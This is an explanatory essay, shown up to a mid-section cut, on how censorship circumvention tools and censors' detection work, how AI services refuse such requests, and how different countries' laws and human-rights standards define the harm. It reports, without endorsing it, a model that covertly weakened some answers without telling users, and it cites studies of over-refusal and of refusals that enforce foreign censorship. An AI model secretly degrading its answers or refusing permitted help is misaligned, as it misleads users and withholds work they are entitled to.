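# AI misuse filters and censorship circumvention: whose definition of harm they apply

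## How circumvention tools work and how an AI service refuses a request

Internet censorship circumvention means reaching websites and online services that a government or local network operator has blocked. People do it with virtual private networks (VPNs), proxies, the Tor network and more specialised programs. Using these tools, or explaining them to others, is a crime in some countries and lawful in most, and some governments pay for their development.

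People can also ask AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude for help getting around censorship. The companies behind those services screen requests for misuse, so they need some notion of what counts as misuse. No notion is neutral here, because one state may prosecute an act that another state funds. Whether an AI service helps or refuses, it therefore applies somebody's idea of harm. To see whose, it helps to know how circumvention tools work and where in an AI service a refusal can come from.

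### How a network blocks a site

Opening a web page takes several steps, and a censor can interfere at each of them. The browser first looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that returns the server's numerical (IP) address. It then contacts the server at that address to set up encryption. During this setup, the browser usually sends the site's name again in readable text, as the journalist Jessica Batke and the computer scientist Laura Edelson explain in *Blocking Circumvention Technologies*. Encryption hides the data exchanged after that.

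The simplest interference happens when a browser looks up a site's address. The network returns a false address, or none, so the browser never finds the site. Users can often get past that by using a different directory, so many censors also keep a list of forbidden IP addresses and discard any traffic bound for them. Many services can share one address, as the digital-rights group EFF points out, so blocking one service this way also blocks the others. A more precise method is inspection, in which equipment along the route reads the site's name in the unencrypted part of the exchange and cuts the connection. China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, uses all of these methods, according to *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

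Some networks show users a notice page when they block access. Others return a misleading error so that users mistake the block for a fault (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*). The survey also lists the drawbacks of blocking for the censor: wrongly blocked sites, spending on equipment and staff, and lost trust. Inspecting all traffic closely would take too many resources, so censors often run a quick, crude check on many connections and analyse only the odd-looking ones in detail.

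### How the tools answer

Most of the tools work by showing the censor a harmless destination. A proxy is a server, usually abroad, that passes traffic on for someone else. If a reader in China wants *The New York Times*, the proxy software sends the request to the proxy, which looks up the newspaper's address, fetches the page and sends it back. The censor's equipment detects a connection to an unremarkable address. This works until the censor realises what the server is and adds it to the blocklist.

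The families of tools differ in who runs the proxy and how well they hide it.

- **VPNs.** A company runs the servers and usually sends each user through one of them. The encryption hides what the user reads. With an ordinary VPN it does not hide the fact that a VPN is running.
- **Shadowsocks and V2Ray.** These are encrypted proxies built with the Great Firewall in mind. Shadowsocks makes its traffic look like a stream of random bytes. Its author, a Chinese programmer, left the project under police pressure. V2Ray is a later toolkit with a protocol of its own, VMess, and it can also wrap traffic so that it resembles ordinary web browsing. People either pay a provider for access or run the software on a server they rent abroad.
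- **Tor.** Volunteers run the servers, and each connection passes through at least three of them, so that none knows both who is asking and what for. Tor publishes the addresses of most of its servers. For people in countries that block those, it offers bridges, which are entry points that it leaves off the public list.
- **Psiphon and Lantern.** These apps combine several methods, so that a block on one need not cut the user off.

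*New structure for guide on censorship circumvention*, an outline for a user guide, suggests Lantern or Psiphon, among other options, for people whose VPN has stopped working. It recommends Tor mainly for people who worry more about being identified as readers of forbidden material than about being blocked.

Renting a server is common among committed users. Habib and colleagues surveyed 1,667 people in China who regularly get round the firewall, and 55% ran their own proxy. The researchers recruited through channels where circumvention enthusiasts gather, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower.

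### Why the disguise matters

Hiding the destination is enough only while the censor looks for forbidden sites. Batke and Edelson write that since about 2010 China has put special effort into finding the tools themselves. Tor was an easy target, and in 2009 the censors copied its public list of servers into their blocklist. Tor then began emailing out new addresses, but the censors had those within a year. By 2016 the censors were reading Tor's source code before each official release and blocking the proxies named in it before anyone in China had used them.

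A private proxy isn't on any list, so the censor has to recognise it by its traffic. The Chinese system does this in two steps. It first compares the visible features of a connection with known patterns, a technique called fingerprinting. Shadowsocks is vulnerable to this because its traffic is unusually random. Since May 2019 the system has examined the first data packet of a connection, and it flags the server if the packet is random enough and has a typical length. The system then connects to the suspect server as a user would, sometimes sending a copy of the flagged packet. If this confirms a proxy, the system may block the address, usually for between twelve hours and several weeks. Researchers who ran 63 test servers reported in 2020 that many received bursts of these probes but only three were blocked.

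In November 2021 the censors added a second, cruder filter. It skipped the probing, watched only connections to popular data centres (where people rent servers), and dropped about a quarter of the connections whose first packet looked suspicious. The censors had stopped using it by March 2023, and outsiders don't know why. Russia has also blocked Shadowsocks and VMess, according to work cited in *CenShaper* (2026), a paper on reshaping proxy traffic. Other studies the paper cites examine subtler giveaways, such as the timing of replies and the traces left by one encrypted connection running inside another.

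A tool that only encrypts its traffic can stand out, so designers try to make the traffic resemble something the censor would rather not block. For some years the best disguise was domain fronting, in which a connection appeared to go to a large cloud service such as Amazon's, which then forwarded it to the real destination. A censor could not block these connections without also blocking the cloud service. But the method depended on the cloud companies' consent, and in 2018 Google and Amazon reconfigured their systems to stop it. Some observers attribute the change to Russian pressure.

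### One request from five people

Suppose an AI service receives this message: "help me set up a proxy on a rented server that my network cannot recognise". After two decades of this contest, the last five words are the technically important part of the request, and also the part most likely to trigger a filter designed to detect evasion.

The message may come from a reporter in a country that blocks news. The press-freedom group RSF teaches journalists about such tools and points them to several, including the Tor Browser. A student may send the same message because a firewall blocks the servers of a favourite game. A teenager may want to appear to be in a country where a site does not ask for proof of age. An office worker may want to get past the company's web filter. Wendzel and colleagues count companies among the bodies that censor, although a company filtering its own network during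 working hours has a claim that a state filtering everyone's does not. A fraudster may want a bank or a shop to see the rented server's address instead of his own.

A competent answer would be nearly the same in every case, but the cases differ in who imposed the restriction and who gets hurt if the restriction fails. The consequences of a bad answer also differ. A student with a poorly disguised proxy loses an evening of play, while a reporter may get a visit from the police. Specialists call a request like this dual use, meaning that its legitimate and harmful purposes look alike from the outside. The reporter can add a sentence of explanation, but the fraudster can add the same sentence.

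### Where an AI service can say no

An AI service can refuse a request through the model itself, through a separate filter, or by acting against the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the GPT-6 Astra model's safeguards against cyberattacks, lists all three: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

A **trained refusal** comes from the main model itself. In training, the company rewards the model for declining some kinds of request, and afterwards the model declines similar ones without the help of another program. Models produce text with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. The refusal can also be partial. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor both at answering unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones. For the proxy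 request, a safe partial answer might explain what a VPN is but leave out the disguise. The company also says that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently to users under 18, so the teenager and the reporter may get different replies if the service knows or guesses the teenager's age.

A **misuse classifier** is a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores the request or the answer for forbidden use. Anthropic uses such classifiers to catch dangerous biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model. When one flags a request, the service passes it to a less capable model or, in other cases, blocks it outright. The classifiers on two other Claude models check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A reporter could therefore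 trigger one by attaching someone else's technical article on evading detection.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers who build on Claude, lists the labels that a classifier refusal can carry. They cover cyber harm, biological harm, building rival AI models, extracting the model's reasoning, and a catch-all category called "general_harms". There is no label for circumvention. If a classifier blocked the proxy request, the refusal would have to be labeled as cyber harm or general harm, or carry no label, which the page describes as a normal outcome. According to the page, benign work can also trigger the cyber and general categories.

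**Action against the account** usually comes later and responds to a pattern of use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes automated detection, human review of flagged material, and penalties that range from a warning to termination, with a right of appeal. The company has stricter rules for models with strong hacking abilities. It can suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and if a business customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity can lead to the suspension of the whole organisation (OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*).

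In practice the layers overlap. OpenAI makes the model more cautious for accounts it judges to be higher risk, so a judgement about the account shows up as an ordinary refusal. Anthropic can use a classifier's finding to change the main model's instructions mid-conversation, so the classifier influences the reply but the model still writes it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this response steering.

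### Why the user often cannot tell which layer acted

The text of a refusal explains little. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The prompts ranged from violent crime to bad specialist advice and did not focus on circumvention. In 77% of cases the model itself replied without doing what the prompt asked, and in 2% a filter blocked the exchange with an error. Of the models' refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% mentioned the company's rules. A reporter who gets the typical refusal is therefore told that the request is wrong or illegal, but may not learn under whose law. The 2% may not be the usual share of filter blocks, because the researchers used a developer interface and consumer apps may filter differently.

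Developers see a little more than users do, but not always enough to tell why a request was refused. On Claude Fable 5, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals are both marked "refusal", and only an additional field, which can be empty, names the classifier (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). When a classifier stops a streamed answer, Anthropic supplies no refusal message, so the app's developer has to write one, and people using a third-party app may be reading that developer's guess about the reason.

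Outside researchers have to infer how a service refused a request from the form of its reply. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, stock replies that recur word for word, and freshly written replies. They assumed that errors and stock replies come from a filter outside the model and that fresh replies come from training. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong, since Li and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-4o often generated refusals in near-template phrases. Some refusals are also unrelated to harm. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), 103 of the 166 refusals from GPT-4.1 in the first round of tests cited length.

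The user's remedy depends on what caused the refusal. A model that refused on its own may comply if given more context, a request blocked by a classifier may go through on another model, and a suspended account requires an appeal. A user who misjudges the cause and keeps rewording a blocked request could produce the kind of pattern that account monitoring is designed to detect.

Sometimes users don't know that a service has refused their request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's documentation disclosed that it would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected loudly, and that within about a day the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible. In an announcement reproduced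 by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said flagged requests would now switch openly to an older model. This limit applied to AI research, not circumvention, but a service could treat a reporter's request for help with a proxy the same way, giving an answer that appears to work but lacks the useful part.

OpenAI's users have encountered something similar. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes a notice that security checks were rerouting some users to another model and that on-screen warnings were planned but not yet in place. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, paying customers complained of answers from a weaker model than the one they had chosen. A reply on behalf of "our team" said that access to some models may be temporarily limited "based on account activity".

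## Where circumvention is banned, tolerated or funded

Whether a request is illegal depends on which country's law applies, and countries differ in which acts they ban as well as in how strict they are. A state can punish people for using a circumvention tool, selling or running one, advertising one, or explaining how to set one up, and many states punish only some of these. An AI service that answers the proxy request is only explaining, so a law against selling VPNs does not by itself make the answer illegal. A law against publishing instructions might, even where the person asking is free to use the tool.

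### China

China's basic rule, set in regulations from the 1990s, is that anyone who connects to a foreign network must use channels the state provides. Police can fine people who don't up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100). Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, describe a list of state-approved tools that let foreign businesses and some others send secure email and open blocked sites, almost certainly under government surveillance. So encryption itself is allowed, and the offence is connecting to a foreign network without permission.

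Jail or a million-yuan fine for using a VPN is extremely rare, according to Batke and Edelson, but the authorities choose whom to punish somewhat arbitrarily, and the people they choose have no effective legal recourse. The risk is greater for Uyghurs and other Turkic peoples in the northwest, who can be detained merely for having a VPN app on their phones. An AI service that told a student in Shanghai "this is illegal" would be correct, but the student would learn little about how risky it is.

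Sellers face more consistent pressure. The government keeps unapproved VPNs out of the mainland app stores, and local authorities have prosecuted black-market sellers of proxy subscriptions, some with tens of thousands of customers.

China has mostly relied on blocking explanations of how to circumvent censorship, and some of its filtering equipment appears to exist mainly to block the websites of tool providers. A draft cybercrime law could add penalties. The Ministry of Public Security published the 68-article draft on 31 January 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticises it for vague offences and for its reach beyond China's borders. The draft would outlaw "helping" others reach blocked content, which Jamestown Foundation's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* interprets as an attack on the developers, tutorial writers and enthusiasts who have kept Chinese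 users connected to the global internet. It would also ban tools for switching IP addresses to evade operators' real-name registration.

A chatbot that explains how to set up a proxy does much the same thing as a tutorial writer. China's draft cybercrime law could still matter to a foreign chatbot company, because it provides for measures against people and organisations abroad who commit cybercrime in China or assist with it. CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*, a law firm's summary, lists technical blocking, asset freezes, and bans on entry and investment. It is unclear whether officials would ever treat an AI answer as assistance. The draft has not yet been enacted, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, which tracks the bill.

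Enforcement has meanwhile tightened under the existing rules. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes a campaign that began in early April 2026 and looked more coordinated across departments than earlier ones, though the account relies on leaked documents and users' reports. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report April* notes that LetsVPN, a well-known tool, announced it would stop operating entirely in mainland China at the end of that month.

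Since September, universities, hospitals and government offices in several parts of China have warned people against circumvention, and some have bought equipment that ties network activity to real names. *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026), a timeline from China Digital Times, takes its title from the slogan "use is illegal". Five days later, the site's *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) examined tender documents for such systems. The buyers wanted to identify each user by name, build profiles, see through encryption, keep evidence and punish violations. China Digital Times, which monitors Chinese censorship from abroad, infers that the emphasis is moving from blocking connections to catching the people who make them. The systems may not do everything the buyers want. If the inference is right, a badly disguised proxy is more dangerous for a user in China than when the usual result was a dropped connection.

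### Russia

In Russia, publishing an explanation of how to get round a block can be an offence, but using a VPN is not.

Russia's restrictions began with VPN providers. A law in force since November 2017 required them to stop Russian users from opening sites on the state's blocklist but did not ban VPNs themselves, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). If a provider refused, telecom operators had to block its service on the orders of Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator. In March 2018, Roskomnadzor set the first limit on explaining how to get round blocks. It applied only to telecom operators' "this site is blocked" pages, where inspectors had found some operators giving customers such advice.

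On 1 March 2024 the limit became general. Eltovskiy and Kurbanov (2024), in *VPN ban*, a note for a law firm's clients, set out the regulator's criteria. Online information is forbidden if it

- describes actions that open prohibited sites,
- gives insight into the methods for doing so,
- encourages people to use those methods,
- offers to sell access, or
- itself provides the access.

Roskomnadzor can restrict the page and demand its removal, and a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 800,000 to 4 million roubles. The regulator may also block the entire website, according to The Moscow Times' *What Should Russians Do if VPNs Are Banned* (2024).

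The lawyers say it remains lawful to use a VPN without spreading information about it, and to describe a VPN that obeys the Russian blocklist. They call writing about other uses of VPNs, such as sending data securely, a grey area. Aliyeva (2024), in *Information about VPN services banned in Russia*, reported that Roskomnadzor published a draft order in August 2024 that would prohibit even scientific and technical descriptions of how to build VPNs that open blocked sites.

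A full answer to the reporter's proxy request would fit the first two criteria on the list. It may still not be an offence, because the offence is disseminating forbidden information on the internet, and a chatbot shows its reply to one person. A regulator could argue that a service which gives the same instructions to anyone who asks is disseminating them. A company could reply that this is closer to a private conversation. Either way, the reporter has committed no offence by using the instructions.

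Under Russian penalties that took effect in September 2025, individuals who advertise VPNs face fines of 50,000 to 80,000 roubles, and companies up to 500,000. People who deliberately search for "extremist" material face fines of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, whether or not they use a VPN (Meduza's *Putin signs law penalizing online searches for content deemed ‘extremist’* (2025)). The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that ordinary VPN users were not affected and that prosecutors would have to prove intent. That assurance is weaker than it sounds because the state applies the word "extremist" widely. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Clamps Down on Online Searches* (2025) lists Instagram and the late Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation among the platforms and organisations designated extremist.

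Accounts conflict on whether using a VPN can lengthen a criminal sentence. OVD-Info (2025), a Russian rights group, reported that the 2025 package made VPN use during a crime an aggravating circumstance. But in July 2026 Anton Tkachev, a senior member of the Duma's information policy committee, said a bill to that effect might pass in the autumn. Ilyukhin (2026), in *Закон об отягчении приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN*, quotes Tkachev as saying that millions of people use the technology every day, "absolutely legally". The 2025 change may have been narrower than the early reports suggested.

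Investigators have gone further than the statutes by treating lawful tools as evidence that a suspect has something to hide. By October 2026 they were citing a VPN on a suspect's phone, or a messenger set to delete messages automatically, as a reason to hold the suspect before trial, according to CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026).

A further proposal would bar Russian hosting companies for a year from renting servers to VPN and proxy owners on a special Roskomnadzor register. The companies would also have to establish who their clients are and what they want a server for (The Moscow Times' *В России начнут наказывать владельцев серверов за размещение VPN* (2026)). The government shelved a proposed charge for VPN use after technical delays and a public backlash, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Russia drops controversial VPN tax following technical delays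 and widespread backlash*, but by October the ministry again wanted to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users.

Russia has dropped its plan to block VPNs with AI, at least on paper. Kommersant's *Власти собирались выявлять VPN-сервисы с помощью ИИ* (2026) reported in October that a draft national plan for AI up to 2030 aimed to make VPN blocking 95% effective. AI was to analyse the features of 70% of the VPN services that the state blocks. The ministry told the newspaper that the current draft contains no such provisions. Experts had warned that such a system could also catch legitimate traffic (TechRadar's *Russia's next tool to fight VPNs appears to be AI*).

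The work continued after the target was removed. In November The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026) reported, citing a planning document that *Forbes* had seen, that Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion roubles (about $27 million) on traffic filtering with machine learning. Kommersant's source had said that the traffic-analysis algorithms now in use are not AI. The two reports may be using different names for the same kind of software. The budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for filtering.

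The Russian state is also a large buyer of VPNs. It spent 14.1 billion roubles on VPN connections for government use in the first nine months of 2024, and that October it announced that it had blocked 197 VPN services (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia blocks nearly 200 VPN services while spending billions purchasing VPNs* (2024)). A Roskomnadzor official said the regulator bans only services "used as a means of bypassing blocking". By that standard, a VPN is harmful only when it is used to get around a state block.

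### Iran, Myanmar and the United Arab Emirates

Freedom House's *Another Door Closes* reports that authoritarian governments increasingly pass laws against circumvention tools, but these laws do not all target the same people.

Iranian prosecutors have used the Computer Crimes Law of 2009 against people who sold circumvention tools. In February 2024 the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which sets internet policy, also prohibited using these tools without a legal permit.

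An early draft of the Myanmar military government's Cybersecurity Law would have jailed people for using a VPN without permission. The version it issued on 1 January 2025 punishes people who set up a VPN or provide VPN services without permission, with one to six months in prison, a fine, or both. The narrower wording gives users only limited reassurance, because soldiers and police had for years stopped people in the street to search their phones for VPNs. A reporter who uses an AI's instructions to build a private proxy may also count as having "set up" a VPN, which makes a home-made tool riskier than a downloaded one.

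In the United Arab Emirates, whether using a VPN is legal depends on its purpose. Under a 2021 decree-law on cybercrime, a person who disguises an IP address to commit a crime or prevent its discovery risks prison and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $545,000). A bank can legally connect its branches by VPN, but a resident who uses one to open forbidden material may be breaking the law, depending on whether opening it is itself a crime.

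### Democracies and age checks

In democracies the disputes concern children, who can use a VPN to avoid a site's age check. *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* (Jones, 2026) describes how lawmakers have turned their attention to VPNs in response. So far they have put nearly all the new duties on websites, and adults remain free to use VPNs.

**The United Kingdom** has required pornography sites to check ages since July 2025, under the Online Safety Act. VPNs remained legal, but the government warned that platforms could be fined for deliberately promoting them to British children as a way around the checks. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to ban VPN companies from serving children. The government opposed the change and chose to consult the public. In October Jones still discussed British VPN restrictions as proposals.

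**Australia** became the first country with a nationwide minimum age for social media when its limit of 16 took effect in December 2025. Platforms must enforce the limit or risk fines, but the law does not punish children or their parents. It also does not ban VPNs, though the online safety regulator expects platforms to look for signs that a young user is using one to get around the limit.

**American states** have tried several designs:

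- *Passed.* A Utah law that took effect in May 2026 can make adult sites liable when minors get round age checks with a VPN. It also forbids those sites to give visitors instructions for doing so, which makes it a rare democratic limit on explaining. It binds only the sites that must check ages, so a newspaper or an AI service can still explain VPNs.
- *Dropped.* A Wisconsin bill would have required adult sites to block visitors who use VPNs. Legislators removed that part in early 2026 after objections from digital-rights groups.
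- *Only proposed.* A Michigan bill from September 2025 would require internet providers to block circumvention tools and would prohibit their promotion or sale for reaching the material it bans. It is the closest American counterpart to the Russian rules, and it had gained little support.

Other laws avoid the VPN question by moving the age check to app stores or operating systems. Utah and Texas have put age-check duties on app stores. From 2027, California will make providers of operating systems, except open-source ones, responsible for establishing a user's age.

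Critics doubt that a ban on VPN companies could work. Carl Dong, who runs one, told Jones that "anyone with $4 and ten minutes can spin up a personal VPN". Dong has a commercial interest in saying so, but the price is realistic. His remark matters for AI services because a rented server is the obvious substitute if a state restricts VPN companies, and people without technical skills can ask a chatbot how to set up a VPN on it. Dong also warns that bans would push casual users towards unaudited free VPNs that make money by selling their users' data.

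### States that support the tools

The United States has paid for circumvention for more than a decade, mainly through the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that Congress finances through the agency responsible for Voice of America. The fund has supported tools including Tor, Psiphon and Lantern. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cut off the fund's grant, and the fund sued to keep the money.

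American sanctions forbid most trade with Iran and could otherwise stop an American company from giving an Iranian a VPN, so the Treasury maintains standing permissions for software and services that help people communicate online. It issued the current version, General License D-2, in September 2022, when Iran restricted the internet during mass protests. The license covers anti-censorship tools. An Iranian who installs one of these tools without a permit may therefore break an Iranian rule, even though the United States expressly allows its export to Iran.

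Support of this kind used to target censorship by authoritarian states. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department was developing a portal, freedom.gov, where people in Europe and elsewhere could see material that their governments ban, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Officials had discussed adding a VPN function that would make visitors appear to be in the United States. The portal was still a plan, but it would mean one democracy helping people evade the blocks of others. That undermines a simple rule AI companies might adopt, which is to help people evade blocks imposed by dictatorships and respect those imposed by democracies.

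### One request under four legal systems

The proxy request is an example of jurisdiction-dependent harm, an act that one country's law treats as harmful and another's treats as harmless or valuable. The table assumes that each of the five people rents a server abroad and lives in the country in the column heading. Only the fraudster breaks the law in all four countries, and the main offence is the fraud. The law's treatment of the reporter varies by country. Russian law also treats the reporter differently from someone who explains the proxy, so the last row covers the explainer.

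| | China | Russia | UAE | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporter** who wants blocked news | Illegal; punishment rare but unpredictable | Legal, except for deliberate searches for "extremist" material | Illegal if opening the site is a crime | Legal |
| **Student** who wants a blocked game | Illegal; punishment rare | Legal | Legal unless playing it is a crime | Legal |
| **Teenager** avoiding an age check | Illegal; punishment rare | Legal, with the same exception | Illegal if viewing the material is a crime | Legal; the site carries the duty |
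| **Office worker** avoiding a company filter | Illegal without an approved connection | A matter for the employer | A matter for the employer, unless the site is forbidden | A matter for the employer |
| **Fraudster** hiding from a bank | Illegal: the fraud and the connection | Illegal: the fraud; the VPN may add to the sentence | Illegal: the fraud and the disguised address | Illegal: the fraud |
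| **Whoever explains** the proxy | The state blocks such pages; a draft law would outlaw "helping" | Illegal to publish online if it opens blocked sites | Legal unless it knowingly assists a crime | Legal unless it knowingly assists a crime |

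## Three views of what an AI service should count as harm

No country's law specifies how an AI company should treat the laws of other countries, so a company that receives the proxy request from China, Russia, the Emirates and Britain has to choose its own standard. It can count as harmful whatever the user's country forbids. It can test that country's rule against international human rights law and disregard the rule if it fails. Or it can disregard the law and consider who gets hurt. OpenAI's published principles for its models include elements of more than one of these standards.

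### Follow the law where the user is

The first argument for following local law is that an AI company has no public mandate. In many countries, legislatures and courts answer, at least loosely, to the people who live under their laws, while a chatbot company in California answers to its owners and customers. If its staff help someone break a Chinese rule because they think the rule is illegitimate, they have judged a state's right to govern. To be consistent, they would have to judge every other state too, including many they know little about.

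OpenAI has expressed a similar reluctance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and explains why they follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of acting on an idea of the public good. OpenAI says that training them to obey only instructions it thought good for society would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The Spec also contains rules that no user can override, some of which are meant to keep models from breaking the law.

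The remark about morality supports following local law less than it seems to. OpenAI was explaining why a model should obey its users and developers even when some people dislike the result. In the proxy case, the user is a reporter who wants help, and a model that refuses because of a Chinese regulation puts the Chinese government ahead of its user. The remark supports following local law only if deferring to a legislature avoids making a judgement, which is the point in dispute. The hard rule about violating laws offers stronger support, although OpenAI does not specify there whose laws it means.

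A better argument is that managers in San Francisco risk little by defying a foreign censor, while their local employees and users may risk a lot. Police in northwest China can detain a Uyghur for having a VPN app, and Russian investigators cite a VPN as a reason to hold a suspect before trial. A helpful answer can expose someone to a penalty that the company does not face and may not have mentioned.

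Democracies also pass laws restricting online access. Australia sets a minimum age for social media, and Utah forbids adult sites from telling visitors how to get around an age check. A company that helps people evade the rules of governments it dislikes needs a reason to treat these laws differently, and any such reason will involve ranking governments. Supporters of local law would rather treat all states alike. They can also argue that a company shut out of a country helps nobody there. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the three goals behind the Spec.

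The main objection to this standard is that it turns a censoring state's law into a safety rule. Companies built safety filters to stop things like weapons instructions. If the same filters enforce a ban on proxies, the reporter gets the same kind of refusal as a bomb-maker, usually phrased as a matter of ethics or legality. The state that blocks the news then also defines harm for the person trying to read it. China already blocks pages that explain circumvention, and a chatbot that declined to explain it would help withhold that information without the state spending anything.

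The damage may also spread across borders. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, warns of "censorship-by-proxy" in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It found that models refused 34% of requests to criticize governments that punish such criticism, and 14% for governments that do not. The requests came from Australia and concerned political speech, not circumvention.

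A supporter of local law can answer that a refusal to someone in Australia breaks the standard, because Australian law permits criticism of the Thai king. The supporter can also agree that a refusal should name the law and the country behind it and should not present a legal limit as an ethical one. The Oversight Board asks companies for notices of this kind. These answers address the mislabelling and the spread of one country's limits to users elsewhere. They still leave the reporter in China without help, which the supporter has to accept to keep the company from choosing among states.

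The standard is also hard to apply. A service usually infers a user's country from the IP address, and someone with a working VPN appears to be in another country. A filter based on local law would therefore refuse people who don't yet have a circumvention tool and answer those who already do.

A company that wants to follow the law can't always tell which law to follow. Russian law lets the reporter use a proxy but forbids publishing instructions for opening blocked sites. The service should therefore help if "the law where the user is" covers what the user may do, but perhaps not if it covers what the service may publish. In Iran's case two states' rules apply at once, since the United States licenses the export of a tool that Iran forbids people to use without a permit. The company can satisfy both by refusing, because the American licence permits help without requiring it. None of the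 laws described so far requires anyone to explain a proxy, so a company that obeys every ban that might apply will tend to refuse whatever any of them forbids.

### Apply international human rights law

Some people accept that a private company shouldn't invent its own standard but deny that the censor's law is the only alternative, because states have already agreed on rules about when they may restrict information. The main text is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 168 member states in 2015. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates has done neither.

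Article 19(1) of the Covenant gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and no state may limit that right. Article 19(2) protects expression, which includes seeking, receiving and sharing information of every kind, "regardless of frontiers", so it covers reading a foreign newspaper. States may limit expression only if the limit meets the conditions in Article 19(3).

Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, explained what these conditions require of laws on encryption and anonymity. David Kaye, an American law professor, was then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. He treated VPNs, proxies and Tor as anonymity tools, so his reading of the conditions applies directly to circumvention:

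1. **Provided by law.** The rule must be public and precise, and it must not leave officials free to apply it as they like. A court or another independent body must supervise its use.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The state must be protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. No other aim will do.
3. **Necessary and proportionate.** The restriction has to be more than useful or reasonable. It must be the least intrusive measure that could achieve the aim, and a state that restricts large numbers of harmless people carries a very heavy burden of justification.

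Kaye concluded that few restrictions on these tools would pass. Where censorship is common, he wrote, a VPN, Tor or a proxy combined with encryption may be a person's only way to get or share information. He therefore wanted states to protect and promote access to such tools. He also said that states undermine free expression when they punish people for making or distributing tools that help activists get online.

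He also rejected treating the use of security tools as a sign of guilt. His example was Ethiopia's prosecution of the Zone 9 bloggers, in which the charges suggested that training in secure communication was itself evidence of a crime. The Russian investigators who now cite a VPN as grounds for detention reason similarly.

The report carries weight as an interpretation by a UN expert, but it does not bind states. Kaye acknowledged that terrorists and ordinary criminals use the same tools. But he complained that governments had generally failed to identify cases where a restriction was necessary and had played down alternatives such as wiretaps and physical surveillance.

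The conditions don't divide the laws in the previous section into those of dictatorships and those of democracies. China's rule that everyone must use state-approved channels restricts a whole population, and the authorities choose whom to punish without giving them effective recourse. It is hard to see how the rule could meet the conditions. Russia's ban on explaining circumvention is more detailed, but a page can break it merely by giving insight into the methods. The draft order that would cover scientific descriptions of VPNs also conflicts with the right to receive scientific information, which Kaye counts as protected.

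Among the American measures, Utah's limit on instructions has a fair chance of passing, because it has a recognised aim, protecting children, and binds only sites that must check ages. Michigan's proposal to make internet providers block circumvention tools for everyone would probably fail, because most of the people affected pose no threat to children.

Whether a ban on circumvention is justified also depends on what the state has blocked. The state has a strong reason to stop people getting round a blocklist that contains only images of child abuse, but if the list also contains the opposition's newspapers, the ban protects an illegitimate restriction along with a legitimate one. A company can't fully assess the ban without knowing what is on the blocklist, and governments don't always publish theirs.

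#### From states to companies

The Covenant binds states, so a company needs another reason to apply it. The usual reason is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which companies are expected to meet but which no international court enforces against them. Kaye stressed that a company's responsibility to respect human rights applies everywhere it operates, whether or not the local state meets its own obligations. He left a full account of companies' duties to later work.

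The Oversight Board applies the principles to AI developers. Under one of them, companies that face conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. The Board takes this to cover government demands that conflict with human rights law. It cites the example of social media companies, some of which respond to laws that violate those rights by blocking material only in the country concerned. The Board wants AI companies to publish a policy on such demands and disclose how they respond to them. So even the human-rights standard can allow a company to obey a rights-violating law in the country that passed it, provided the company keeps the restriction narrow and discloses it.

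#### When a rule loses its claim to obedience

Philosophers make a parallel argument that does not rely on treaties. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) draws on it to argue that an AI model should not treat every rule as deserving compliance. Three of the philosophers it cites disagree about how far the argument goes.

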